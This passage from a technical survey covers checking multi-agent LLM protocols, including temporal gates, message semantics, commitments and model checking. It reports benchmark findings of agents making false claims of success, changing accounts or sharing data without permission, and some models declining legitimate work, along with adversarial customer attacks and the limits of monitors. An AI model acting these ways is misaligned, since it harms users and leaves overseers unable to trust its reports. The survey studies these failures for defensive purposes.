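ContrAgent checks a tool call only once it is complete. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks the call while the model is generating it. Agent-C's rules can require that one call comes before or after another, and they can refer to stored data. For example, one rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to a gift card, so Agent-C looks up how the customer paid.

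After the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then checks whether some continuation of the trace can satisfy the rules. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. If it finds none or runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another.

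If a model's token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. For commercial models behind a web interface, it has to resubmit the whole prompt. On retail tasks with a small open model, going back gave a utility of 42%, versus 37% for resubmitting, and the model wrote 40% fewer tokens. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error instead of making a call.

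Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that satisfies this test still satisfies it after any call that Agent-C returns, and that every run that ends normally complies with the rules. If the model stops while a required call is still missing, the run ends with an error instead. Like other monitors, Agent-C can report such a run as incomplete, but it can't make the model produce the missing call.

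The tests used τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who contacts a retail or airline service agent. Kamath and colleagues added 17 attacks in each setting, where the customer wants something that the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which applies rules with a trigger and a condition, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. These are the retail results for the open model Qwen3-32B:

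| Guard | Conformance | Utility | Harm under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

Utility here is the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy. A guard can therefore raise utility just by turning rule-breaking completions into compliant ones. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C with the same model (38.7% against 35.8%).

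Agent-C also helped stronger models. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks, and it did what the attacker wanted in 29% of the retail attacks. With Agent-C, it always conformed and never did what the attacker wanted, while utility rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without a guard.

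Agent-C added a moderate delay. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guard and 494 with DynaGuard.

The conformance figure of 100% follows from the proof if the formal rules match the written policy. The match is weaker where a policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation, because Kamath and colleagues represented this with an extra tool that the agent itself calls to record the confirmation in the trace. An agent that wrongly believes the customer has agreed can therefore satisfy the formal rule, just as an Executor could if its own report of an approval counted as an approval.

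### Are the rules people need safety rules?

A gate that can only block is enough if the rules that matter are safety properties. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) report evidence that seems to support this. The tool checks agents' workflow graphs before use and can also monitor their runs. Its language has seven forms of temporal rule, all safety properties. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy, software deployment and compliance, and all 15 could be expressed in the language.

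However, the language's designers chose the policies themselves, and deliberately picked ones that would use all seven forms. They acknowledge that they were unlikely to propose a requirement that didn't fit the language. They took their motivation from outside sources such as European data protection law, but the bias remains because they still decided which requirements to include and how to express them.

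The translation into safety rules also changed what some policies mean. In Agentproof, "a → F b" requires only that b occurs before a occurs again. The policy for deployment approval has this form:

deploy → F approve

The monitor reports a violation if a second deployment follows the first without an approval in between. A single deployment never breaks the policy, even if nobody approves it. In the repair team, the corresponding rule would let the Executor carry out a plan before getting approval. Agentproof's rule language has no past-time operators, and its "until" does not accept negated events, so it cannot express either version of R1. A separate check comes closer to R1 by testing whether any path through the workflow reaches a sensitive tool without going through a human step.

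A less selective sample points the other way. Of the 97 project formulas that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart tested, 43 never get a verdict and so cannot be safety properties. That means at least 44% of the sample are not safety properties. These formulas were not written for language-model agents, and nobody seems to have done a comparable survey for agents, so the share of agent rules that a gate could enforce is still unknown.

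### Gates in a team

SOPBench and τ-bench each test a single agent that serves a customer and calls tools, not a conversation between several agents under a shared protocol. Xiao and colleagues leave contracts for multi-agent systems to future work. They mention FORGE, which enforces policies in multi-agent deployments, but its policies can only require that something has already happened, not that an agent must follow up later. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the stored data while Agent-C checks a call, which is often untrue in a team of agents.

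If a gate blocks a message between two agents, the intended receiver gets nothing and may wait indefinitely. In the benchmarks, the gate only has to send an explanation to the agent whose call it blocked, which can then try something else. With several agents, the gate would have to inform the receiver as well, and the protocol has to allow for that.

Separate gates can also deadlock a team. Suppose the Executor's gate blocks any work on the machine before an approval, while the Reviewer's gate blocks any approval before the Executor has sent a test result. If the Executor has to work on the machine to run the test, neither agent can proceed, even though both gates enforce their safety rules correctly. ContrAgent's check for conflicting contracts would miss this problem because it checks for rules that no trace can satisfy together, and a trace in which nothing happens satisfies both. Finding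 the deadlock would require model-checking the protocol before installing the gates.

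## Checking what messages mean

A gate can stop the Executor from starting a repair without an approval, but it cannot determine whether the Reviewer believes the plan is safe, as R6 requires. A Reviewer that has studied plan A and one that approves every plan it receives can send the same message at the same moment. The two runs then have the same trace, although R6 may hold in only one of them. By the sufficiency condition, no exact monitor for R6 can work from the messages alone.

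### Sincerity in the FIPA standard

The best-known standard for agent messages nevertheless made belief part of its rules. It came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines 22 message types, including "inform", with which agent i tells agent j that a proposition φ is true. The definition has two parts:

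- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j already believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but considers one of them more likely. In words, an agent may inform another of φ only if it believes φ and does not believe that the other already has a view on φ. The message is intended to make the receiver believe φ too, but the standard does not guarantee this. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ, but whether it adopts the belief depends on how much it trusts the sender.

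Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2005), in *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, call the first half of the precondition the sincerity condition. They drop the second half, which excludes redundant messages, because they regard it as a convention of human conversation. That rule would also be a nuisance in the repair team, because a Reviewer could not repeat an approval as a precaution if it believed that the Executor had already received the first one.

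FIPA defines many other message types as special cases of "inform". For example, an agent that accepts a proposal informs the other agent that it intends the proposed action to happen. To send the message correctly, the sender must believe it has this intention. FIPA's "cancel" message likewise reports only that the sender no longer has an intention. A Reviewer that used "cancel" to revoke an approval would need to send a separate request asking the Executor to stop.

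Any agent that uses the message types must follow these definitions. But according to a footnote, an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and the standard does not cover such cases.

### Wooldridge's argument

Between 1998 and 2000, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge argued that nobody can test whether an agent conforms to a definition of this kind. The argument runs as follows:

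1. A communication standard needs a conformance test that an independent observer can carry out. Without one, a vendor's claim to follow the standard means little.
2. The definition of "inform" constrains the sender, which must believe the content. Testing conformance is therefore a problem of program verification: given a program, show that it believes φ whenever it informs another agent of φ.
3. Verification requires a way to determine which states of the program count as believing φ. For beliefs of the FIPA kind, no agreed way exists.
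4. So nobody can test whether a program conforms to the meaning of "inform", although checking the syntax of its messages is trivial.

The argument applies even when vendors disclose their source code, because the third premise also covers an observer who has all of it. Suppose a Reviewer program stores the entry "plan A: safe", sends its approval, and then moves its own inspection robot away from the machine. The program believes that the plan is safe if a belief is a stored entry, but not if a belief is a readiness to act on something, and the observer cannot tell from the code which definition is right.

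Restricting the kind of program is one way to avoid the third premise. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, agree that there is in general no way to attribute mental states to agents, so they define the meaning of messages for a single agent programming language. In such a language, beliefs can be an explicit part of the program's state. This helps a team whose members all use the language, but an open standard cannot require everyone to use it.

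Paurobally and colleagues write that the charge of unverifiability can be contested, but they do not argue the point in their paper. They keep FIPA's use of beliefs and move sincerity and trust into a separate layer of assumptions, which a designer can relax for uncooperative agents. This simplifies proofs about protocols, but the agents' sincerity is still assumed rather than tested.

### Knowledge as indistinguishable states

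Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, repairs the definition by replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. The local state of agent i consists of its current position in its program and the values of its variables. Two states of the whole system are indistinguishable for i if i's local state is the same in both. The formula Kᵢφ, "i knows φ", is true in a state if φ is true in every state that i cannot distinguish from it. The rule for "inform" is then:

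inform(i, j, φ) → Kᵢφ

Suppose plan A is safe only if the pressure in a pipe is below 5 bar. A Reviewer program that approves the plan without any information about the pressure is in the same local state at 3 bar and at 9 bar. It therefore does not know that the plan is safe, and it fails the test no matter how often its approvals are right. A program that reads an accurate gauge and stores the value is in a different local state at each pressure, so it can pass.

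This rule is stricter than R6. Every state is indistinguishable from itself, so an agent can know φ only if φ is true, whereas a belief can be false. If the gauge may be faulty, then in some states it shows 3 bar while the real pressure is 9 bar. The program then never knows that the plan is safe, however carefully its developer wrote it. It could still send the weaker message that the gauge shows 3 bar.

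To prove conformance, Wooldridge derives a set of temporal and epistemic formulas from the programs, then shows that the requirement for each message follows from them. The formulas describe all possible runs and include the principle that a program knows the values of its own variables. The paper's example is a program with one variable, x. One of the program's messages is a "refrain", a promise not to do something until a condition becomes true.

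| Line | Instruction | Why the program conforms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set x to 5 | No message |
| 1 | If x = 5, go to line 3 | No message |
| 2 | Inform: x ≠ 5 | The program always skips this line |
| 3 | Refrain from sending "x > 6" until x = 7 | Only line 7 sends that message, and x is 7 by then |
| 4 | If x > 6, go to line 7 | No message |
| 5 | Add 1 to x | No message |
| 6 | Go to line 4 | No message |
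| 7 | Inform: x > 6 | x is 7, and the program knows the value of x |

The test on line 7 is possible because the message is about the program's own variable. For a message about a pipe, the proof would also need a model of the pipe and the gauge.

The repair requires access to the agent's program. An outside monitor receives only messages, which many different programs could have produced. If the Reviewer is a person, there is no program to examine.

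If the Reviewer is a language model, its written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of what it believes. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that models can become strongly confident of an answer and continue writing without revealing this. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when models reached opposite conclusions on the same question, their reasoning was 96% as similar as when their conclusions matched.

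### Making the meaning public

The computer scientist Munindar Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that agent messages should be defined by their public consequences, because communication is public and mental states are private. Similarly, a person who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever the person intended.

A set of rules about message order is public too, but it doesn't define what the messages mean. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, point out that designers then have to agree on meanings separately, and that the parties may interpret the same message differently. Two vendors' Executors could follow the same diagram, but one might treat an approval as permission for a single attempt and the other as permission to retry until the repair succeeds.

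On Singh's account, a message creates commitments. Singh takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that every statement makes three claims, and turns each claim into a commitment by the sender. If the Reviewer informs the Executor that plan A is safe, the commitments are:

| Claim | What the Reviewer is committed to | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Plan A is safe | By comparing it with the facts |
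| Subjective | The Reviewer believes that plan A is safe | Only indirectly, from the Reviewer's other messages and actions |
| Practical | The Reviewer has reason to know whether plan A is safe | By appeal to an authority that the team recognises |

R6 is the content of the subjective commitment, and Singh accepts that agents in an open system cannot reliably check it. Contradictory messages can provide some evidence. If the Reviewer tells the Executor that plan A is safe and tells the Operator at about the same time that it is dangerous, a monitor that receives both messages can report the contradiction. It cannot determine which message was insincere, or whether the Reviewer changed its assessment between the two.

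The advantage of the public definition is that the approval has consequences even if nobody can check R6. If plan A wrecks the machine, the Reviewer has broken its objective commitment, whether or not it was sincere. Under FIPA's definition, a sincere Reviewer would have used "inform" correctly and a careless one might not have, but the damage would not show whether the Reviewer had been sincere or careless.

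### The life cycle of a commitment

Venkatraman and Singh (1999), in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, write a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Agent x, the debtor, owes p to agent y, the creditor. G is the context, usually the multiagent system in which the two agents work, and it can act as an authority over them. The content p may be conditional. In their fish auction example, an auctioneer who announces a price commits to delivering the fish if exactly one bidder accepts.

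Suppose the Executor promises the Operator a report on plan A if it carries out the plan. The Executor is the debtor, the Operator is the creditor, the condition is exec A, and the content is a report on A. If the Executor never starts plan A, it owes no report.

Six operations change commitments:

| Operation | Who performs it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment exists |
| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor has fulfilled the commitment, which ends |
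| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws the commitment |
| Release | Creditor or context | The commitment ends as neither a success nor a failure |
| Delegate | Debtor or context | Another agent becomes the debtor |
| Assign | Creditor or context | Another agent becomes the creditor |

Commitments about other commitments, called metacommitments, regulate these operations. For example, the team could let the Executor cancel a promised report only if it commits to sending one later. In the fish auction, a metacommitment releases the bidder from paying if the fish is spoiled.

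A protocol of this kind gives agents more freedom than a fixed sequence of messages. Singh notes that agents can skip steps as long as the right commitments exist. For example, an Executor could promise a report without waiting for a request, and the Operator would be in the same position as if it had asked. A monitor that requires a request before each promise would flag this as a violation.

### Testing compliance from one agent's records

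Venkatraman and Singh show how an agent can test whether others keep their commitments, using only the messages it has sent or received. The method works as follows for the Operator.

1. The team specifies which message performs which operation. For example, the promise creates the commitment and the report discharges it.
2. The Operator stores its messages together with their vector clocks.
3. It orders the messages by their clocks. Concurrent messages have no order, so the record may branch.
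4. It treats each message as a state in which the corresponding operation has occurred.
5. A model checker tests whether the record satisfies the protocol's rules, for example whether a path leads from each promise to a report.

The model checker treats the promise as fulfilled if a report appears on at least one path, because the branches represent concurrent messages rather than alternative futures. Constructing every possible ordering of the messages instead could make the number of states grow exponentially. Venkatraman and Singh prove that the shorter check gives the same result. The proof relies on their message patterns, which ensure that the message that finally settles a commitment comes causally after the one that created it.

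The patterns matter most when a commitment changes hands. Suppose the Executor has carried out plan A, promises a report, and then delegates the report to a Helper:

| Message | Does the Operator receive it? | Who owes the report, by the Operator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Executor promises the Operator a report | Yes | Executor |
| Executor tells the Helper that it now owes the report | No | Executor |
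| Executor tells the Operator about the delegation | Yes | Helper |
| Helper sends the Operator the report | Yes | Nobody |

If the Executor informed only the Helper, the Operator would still hold the Executor responsible and would not recognise the Helper's report as settling the promise, so the delegation pattern requires both messages. With these patterns, the creditor always receives the messages that create and resolve a commitment owed to it, so the Operator can check whether it has received what it was promised without a central monitor.

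A commitment can be harder to check when it depends on messages between other agents. In the fish auction, the auctioneer can prove that a successful bidder has backed out, but a bidder usually cannot prove that the auctioneer has cheated, because a second bid, which the bidder may not have received, would release the auctioneer from the offer. Or suppose the Executor promises Operator 1 a repair today unless another Operator reports an emergency. If the repair doesn't happen, Operator 1 cannot tell from its own record whether the Executor broke the promise. The two Operators can find out by combining their records, and Venkatraman and Singh prove that a combined record is enough if it covers all the commitments involved.

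The method assumes that the network delivers every message and that agents do not forge timestamps. If the network loses the Helper's report, the Operator will wrongly conclude that the Helper still owes the report. The method relies on a separate component to enforce the basic order of messages. This component sits between each agent and the rest of the system and makes the agent follow its role.

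### Insincere promises and promises without a date

An agent can keep a commitment that it never meant to keep. Suppose the Executor promises a report with no intention of writing one, then sends it only because the Operator keeps asking. Sending the report discharges the commitment, and the record might be identical to that of an Executor that meant to send the report but forgot until reminded. An Executor that intends to send the report may also crash and break its promise. This difference between intention and outcome may not matter to the Operator, since it needs the report.

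For R6 the gap is more serious, because the Executor relies on the Reviewer's judgement before anyone can compare it with the facts. The team could require every approval to include the pressure reading and the calculation used to justify the approval. A monitor can check that both are present, that the reading matches the gauge's log, and that the arithmetic is correct. A Reviewer could attach all this and still doubt the plan, but the Executor would have a reason to start the repair that doesn't depend on the Reviewer's sincerity.

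Commitments also have to concern something the creditor can observe. Venkatraman and Singh simplify by assuming that a discharge message occurs only when its content is true. This assumption is nearly harmless for a promise to send a report, because the message delivers the report, although someone still has to check that the file isn't empty. If the Executor promises a working machine, its "done" message is much weaker evidence that the machine works.

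A promise without a deadline has the same problem as R2. If no report has arrived, the Operator can list the commitment as pending but cannot prove a breach. The same is true of the fish auction, where bidders commit only to paying eventually.

The Operator can detect some breaches even when a promise has no deadline. If the Executor cancels the report and no metacommitment allows this, the cancellation is a violation. A promise not to do something, such as not to restart the machine before the Operator has read the report, is a safety property, so the Operator can detect a breach as soon as it learns of the restart. For the report, the Operator should ask the Executor to include a deadline in the promise.

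## Following the protocol and reaching the goal

An Executor that sends its report before the deadline has kept its promise, even if the machine is still broken. R7 requires the repair to remove the fault. This requirement concerns the machine, and agents can follow every protocol rule without meeting it.

### Four runs of one repair

Suppose a pump has stopped and plan A is to replace its motor. The new motor fixes the pump if the old one has burnt out, but not if a power cable is broken. In either case, the run conforms to the protocol if and only if the Executor waits for approval.

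| Trace | Cause of the fault | Conforms? | Pump works afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| request A, approve A, exec A | Motor | Yes | Yes |
| request A, approve A, exec A | Cable | Yes | No |
| request A, exec A | Motor | No | Yes |
| request A, exec A | Cable | No | No |

All four combinations of conformance and success can occur, so neither implies the other. Each of the two traces appears once with a working pump and once with a broken one, so by the sufficiency condition no monitor can check R7 exactly from these events. Testing the pump afterwards can show whether it works, but not whether the Reviewer approved the plan.

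If the Executor carries out the approved plan and the cable turns out to be broken, no agent has violated a rule. The Reviewer had to judge whether plan A was safe, and it was. A team that does nothing also conforms, because R1, R4 and R5 only restrict when an execution may start.

### Goals written as formulas

One might object that a goal is just another formula, which a monitor can check like any other rule. This is true if the monitor can observe the end state. Suppose the pump has a sensor, and the proposition flow is true at every event where the sensor measures running water. R7 then becomes:

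F(exec ∧ X F flow)

In words, an execution starts at some point, and water flows at some later event. This is a co-safety property, because success is certain once water flows after an execution. With the sensor, a successful repair and a useless one no longer produce the same trace.

The monitor can confirm success, but it can report failure only if there is a deadline or the session ends, because another repair might still work. If the Operator wants the pump to keep working forever, the formula becomes F G flow, which no finite trace can prove or disprove. A guarantee period of thirty days would make the goal checkable again.

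Many tests of language-model agents define success by an observable end state. τ-bench, for example, mainly checks whether the final database matches the one the task should produce.

The objection fails for goals that depend on facts that never enter the trace, as R7 does when the pump has no sensor. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used language models to judge recorded customer-service conversations and found that the conversation alone does not reliably reveal errors in the final database. More sensors or database queries can supply the missing facts.

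A monitor alone cannot check whether agents have reached a goal that requires a judgement of quality. Suppose the Operator wants a repair report that a new technician can understand. The monitor can check that the report has arrived and contains every required section, but a person or a classifier has to judge whether it is clear. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) presents 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain medical care. The cases include 134 rules of conduct that require a judgement about the conversation, and the automatic grade leaves them all out.

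Whether a goal was reached can also depend on what would have happened if the agents had not acted. Suppose the motor had only overheated, and the pump restarts because the motor cooled down while the Executor was working. The trace satisfies the formula for R7, although the repair removed no fault. Temporal operators describe the order of events, not their causes, so to tell whether the repair restarted the pump, the team would need a model of the pump or a comparison with similar pumps that nobody repaired.

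In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found successes of this kind in τ-bench. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out. Some of these runs counted as successes only by accident.

Finally, the goal may be a joint result that no single message reveals. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. Under its private instructions, the first agent earned two points per unit of A and one per unit of B. The second agent's instructions reversed these values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods equally yields 300.

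A checker rejected any message that broke the negotiation protocol. With each of two language models, all 30 negotiations ended in an agreement, but the agreements' total value to the agents averaged only 78% of the maximum for one model and 83% for the other. The experimenters could calculate these percentages because they had set the agents' values. A monitor that reads only the messages cannot calculate them, and if it asked the agents for their values, the result would depend on the agents' honesty. Both models were small and more than a year old. Stronger models may reach better agreements, but the monitor still could not confirm that they had.

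### Successful runs that broke the rules

A good result reveals just as little about how the agents reached it. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state through violations of procedure. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, published in March 2026, assesses agents on four axes:

- Utility: whether the agent completed the task.
- Efficiency: how much time, text and how many tool calls it used.
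- Interaction quality: how well it served the user, for example whether it respected the user's wishes and answered every question.
- Procedural integrity: whether its actions complied with the policy, and whether its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions were true.

A successful run counts as clean only if it passes six yes-or-no checks, four on integrity and two on interaction quality. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench:

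| Model and domain | Successful runs | Successful and clean runs | Share of successes that were corrupt | Tasks with four successes | Tasks with four clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
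| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 ranks above Kimi-K2-Thinking when only success is counted, but below it when the checks are included. The judge was fairly reliable when it reported a problem. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. Their review does not show how many violations the judge missed.

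"Corrupt" is a broader term than "non-conforming". Actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the errors in the airline cases, depending on the model. Most other errors were false statements, for example about a refund rule, a price or an action the agent had not carried out. A temporal monitor could detect the forbidden actions directly, but it would need reliable labels to detect the false statements.

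Sharma and colleagues reached a similar result with AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge recorded traces against them. They applied it to 424 traces from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that also covers telecom support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the full reward in 58 traces, and 48 of these (83%) contained at least one violation of procedure.

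In one of those traces, a customer with seven flight bookings suspected that some were duplicates. The agent found and cancelled the right two, but it repeatedly wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. Breaches of this formatting rule make up 449 of the 723 violations that Sharma and colleagues report for Claude. Other violations were more serious. Seven times, another model, o4-mini, changed a customer's account without first checking the customer's identity, much as an Executor might start a repair without approval.

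The formatting rule has an even larger effect in a study that used fixed temporal rules instead of a language-model judge. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 traces from τ²-bench through ContrAgent, the monitor they also used to block tool calls. They included 37 policy rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls, and omitted rules that depend on facts in the database. For Claude 3.7, the shares of tasks were:

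| Domain | Four successes in four runs | Also free of violations | Free of violations, ignoring the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25% | 0% | 19% |

Claude 3.7's zeros are mostly due to the formatting rule, which between 97% and 99% of its successful traces broke. Without that rule, almost the whole gap disappears on retail tasks, but about a quarter of the reliably completed airline and telecom tasks still involved some other violation. Because a trace either conforms or doesn't, a single rate counts a misplaced sentence the same as a skipped identity check. A team should therefore count violations separately for each rule.

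The models in these three studies date from 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Vasudevan and colleagues tested 14 newer models, running each model three times on each of 47 patient cases. A program checked every action for permission and evidence as the agent took it. Of the 921 runs that reached all the required outcomes, 254 (28%) broke a rule. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

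Missing permission was the most common fault. In one case, a patient who needed a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact the primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and cited the earlier consent, which didn't cover the clinic. A rule like R1, which requires only that some consent came first, would have allowed this. To catch it, the team would need a rule like R5 that ties each consent to a recipient.

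The agents do not seem to have broken rules to save effort. Successful runs took 80 steps on average with a violation and 56 without. The share with a violation also rose with difficulty, from 11% in the easiest group of cases to 45% in the hardest.

Unclear instructions can also lead to violations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models carrying out office tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the model also made changes the user had not authorised, but on tasks with unambiguous instructions the share was 4.1%. These rates aren't comparable with the 28% or the 83%, because each study counted violations of different rules.

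Pressure to finish increases violations. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), 12 open models committed more violations when the test software prompted them to continue whenever they stopped before completing the task. Almost all the violations occurred after the agent had received the rule, and in most of the runs examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Reminding an agent of a rule may therefore not be enough. A gate that blocks the forbidden action works regardless of how the agent weighs the rule against the task.

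### Conforming runs that failed

Agents also commonly follow the rules but fail the task. In Xiao and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 followed all the checked rules in all four runs on 89% of retail tasks, but it also succeeded in all four runs on only 47%. For o4-mini, the figures were 92% and 41%.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tested 19 models on 41 tasks in a simulated company, using a commercial product that imitates business software. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 47% were correct and 40% contained a violation. The other 13% broke no rule but did not achieve the goal, for example because the agent declined the work or gave a wrong answer.

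The four models with the fewest violations differed greatly in how much work they did:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Correct runs | Runs with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 81 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 88 | 8 |
| Nova Pro | 28 | 30 | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 78 | 16 |

A company that looked only at violations would rate these models equally, although Nova Pro completed less than half as many tasks as any of the other three. To keep models from scoring well by refusing everything, Sadon and colleagues paired some tasks with a version in which the requested action is proper, and counted refusing that version as a violation. This catches unjustified refusals in those versions, but not wrong answers or unfinished work elsewhere. The counts of correct runs are somewhat less certain than the counts of violations, because a person reviewed every suspected violation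 but only code checked whether a run was correct.

The agent's own report can't replace a check of the goal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a run a "false success" if the agent claims success without having reached the goal. In the patient cases, 717 final reports clearly claimed that the work was complete, and 233 of them (32%) came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome. False claims were also the most common violation in the simulated company. Typically, the agent told a customer or colleague that it had made a change that the system had refused.

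### Checking the protocol before the run

Some failures come from the protocol itself, such as the deadlock between two gates that each wait for the other agent. This can happen without any agent breaking a rule, so a monitor that checks only for violations does not detect it. A model checker can find such faults before the team starts work.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, combine model checking with language models that write and repair the protocol. The method has four steps:

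1. Given a description of the task, a language model lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the channels on which agents may send each type of message.
2. The model writes a program for each agent's part in the protocol. A translator converts these programs into TLA+, a formal language for describing concurrent systems.
3. A model checker explores every order in which the agents could act and every choice they could make, with a limit on the number of messages waiting in each channel. It looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end.
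4. If it finds a fault, it outputs the sequence of steps that leads there. The language model uses this counterexample to correct the programs, and the check starts again.

In one test task, seven agents write a survey paper. In the first version of the protocol, a data analyst answered one request from each of four researchers and then stopped. The model checker found a run of 97 steps in which the reviewer asked a researcher for revisions and the researcher sent the analyst a second request, which the analyst would never read because it had stopped. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. After two corrections, the checker explored 7.7 million states without finding a fault.

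All 48 protocols in the test eventually passed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 correctly on the first attempt, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs each. Only 4 of the 16 hardest passed on the first attempt. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs. Every final check took less than a minute.

These results hold only within the limits of the check, which normally allowed up to three waiting messages per channel. Xia and colleagues repeated the check with limits of five and seven messages on the five hard tasks with the most channels. Four tasks passed again, but the check of the fifth ran out of time at every limit, including the original limit of three. Some repairs simplified the protocol so that the check would finish, which can remove behaviour that the task needed.

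The proof applies to agents that follow the verified programs, but a language model receives its program only in its prompt and may deviate from it. Xia and colleagues therefore compared four ways of running the 48 tasks with gpt-5-mini, using 432 simulated runs for each. In some runs they deliberately made tools fail.

| How the agents coordinated | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
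|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, with a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompt, without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handled all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Free chat without a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress. The monitor rejected operations outside the protocol's list, such as messages on undeclared channels, but it did not check the order of steps. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to agents that took steps in the wrong order, and they propose adding a record of each agent's position in its program. A temporal monitor could detect these deviations.

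The mediator made coordination violations impossible, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt and left some work unfinished. Enforcing a protocol more strictly can therefore reduce success if the protocol does not provide for such failures.

Xia and colleagues tested whether verification itself helped by comparing verified and unverified protocols on 15 tasks, using the monitor with both. Verification reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised average completion of objectives from 72.6% to 82.1%.

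The model checker tested only safety properties. It did not test whether the agents would reach their goal, because a valid protocol may let a reviewer reject drafts forever. It also did not assess the quality of the work, so the seven agents could follow their verified protocol and still produce a poor survey.

However, a check in advance can establish that the rules leave some way to reach the goal. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for each of their patient cases. A program searched for a sequence of permitted actions that reached every required outcome, and a second test replayed the sequence using only the tools and information available to an agent. In seven of the hard cases, all 52 runs that reached every required outcome broke a rule, although a permitted route existed.

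When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route, the share of runs that reached every outcome without a violation rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could usually follow a permitted route but often failed to find one. The program could find the routes because it had a complete description of each simulated case. A maintenance team has no such description of a broken pump, so it can check in advance that a repair is permitted but not that it will work.

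## Cases where a broken protocol endangers people

A wrong repair in the running example damages a pump. Agents also coordinate by message in aviation, road traffic and hospitals, where a fault can kill people. The fault may be in the order of the messages, their content or the protocol itself, and a monitor that checks a run against the protocol cannot detect all three kinds.

### The collision over Überlingen

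Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which only alerts the crew. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as to climb or descend.

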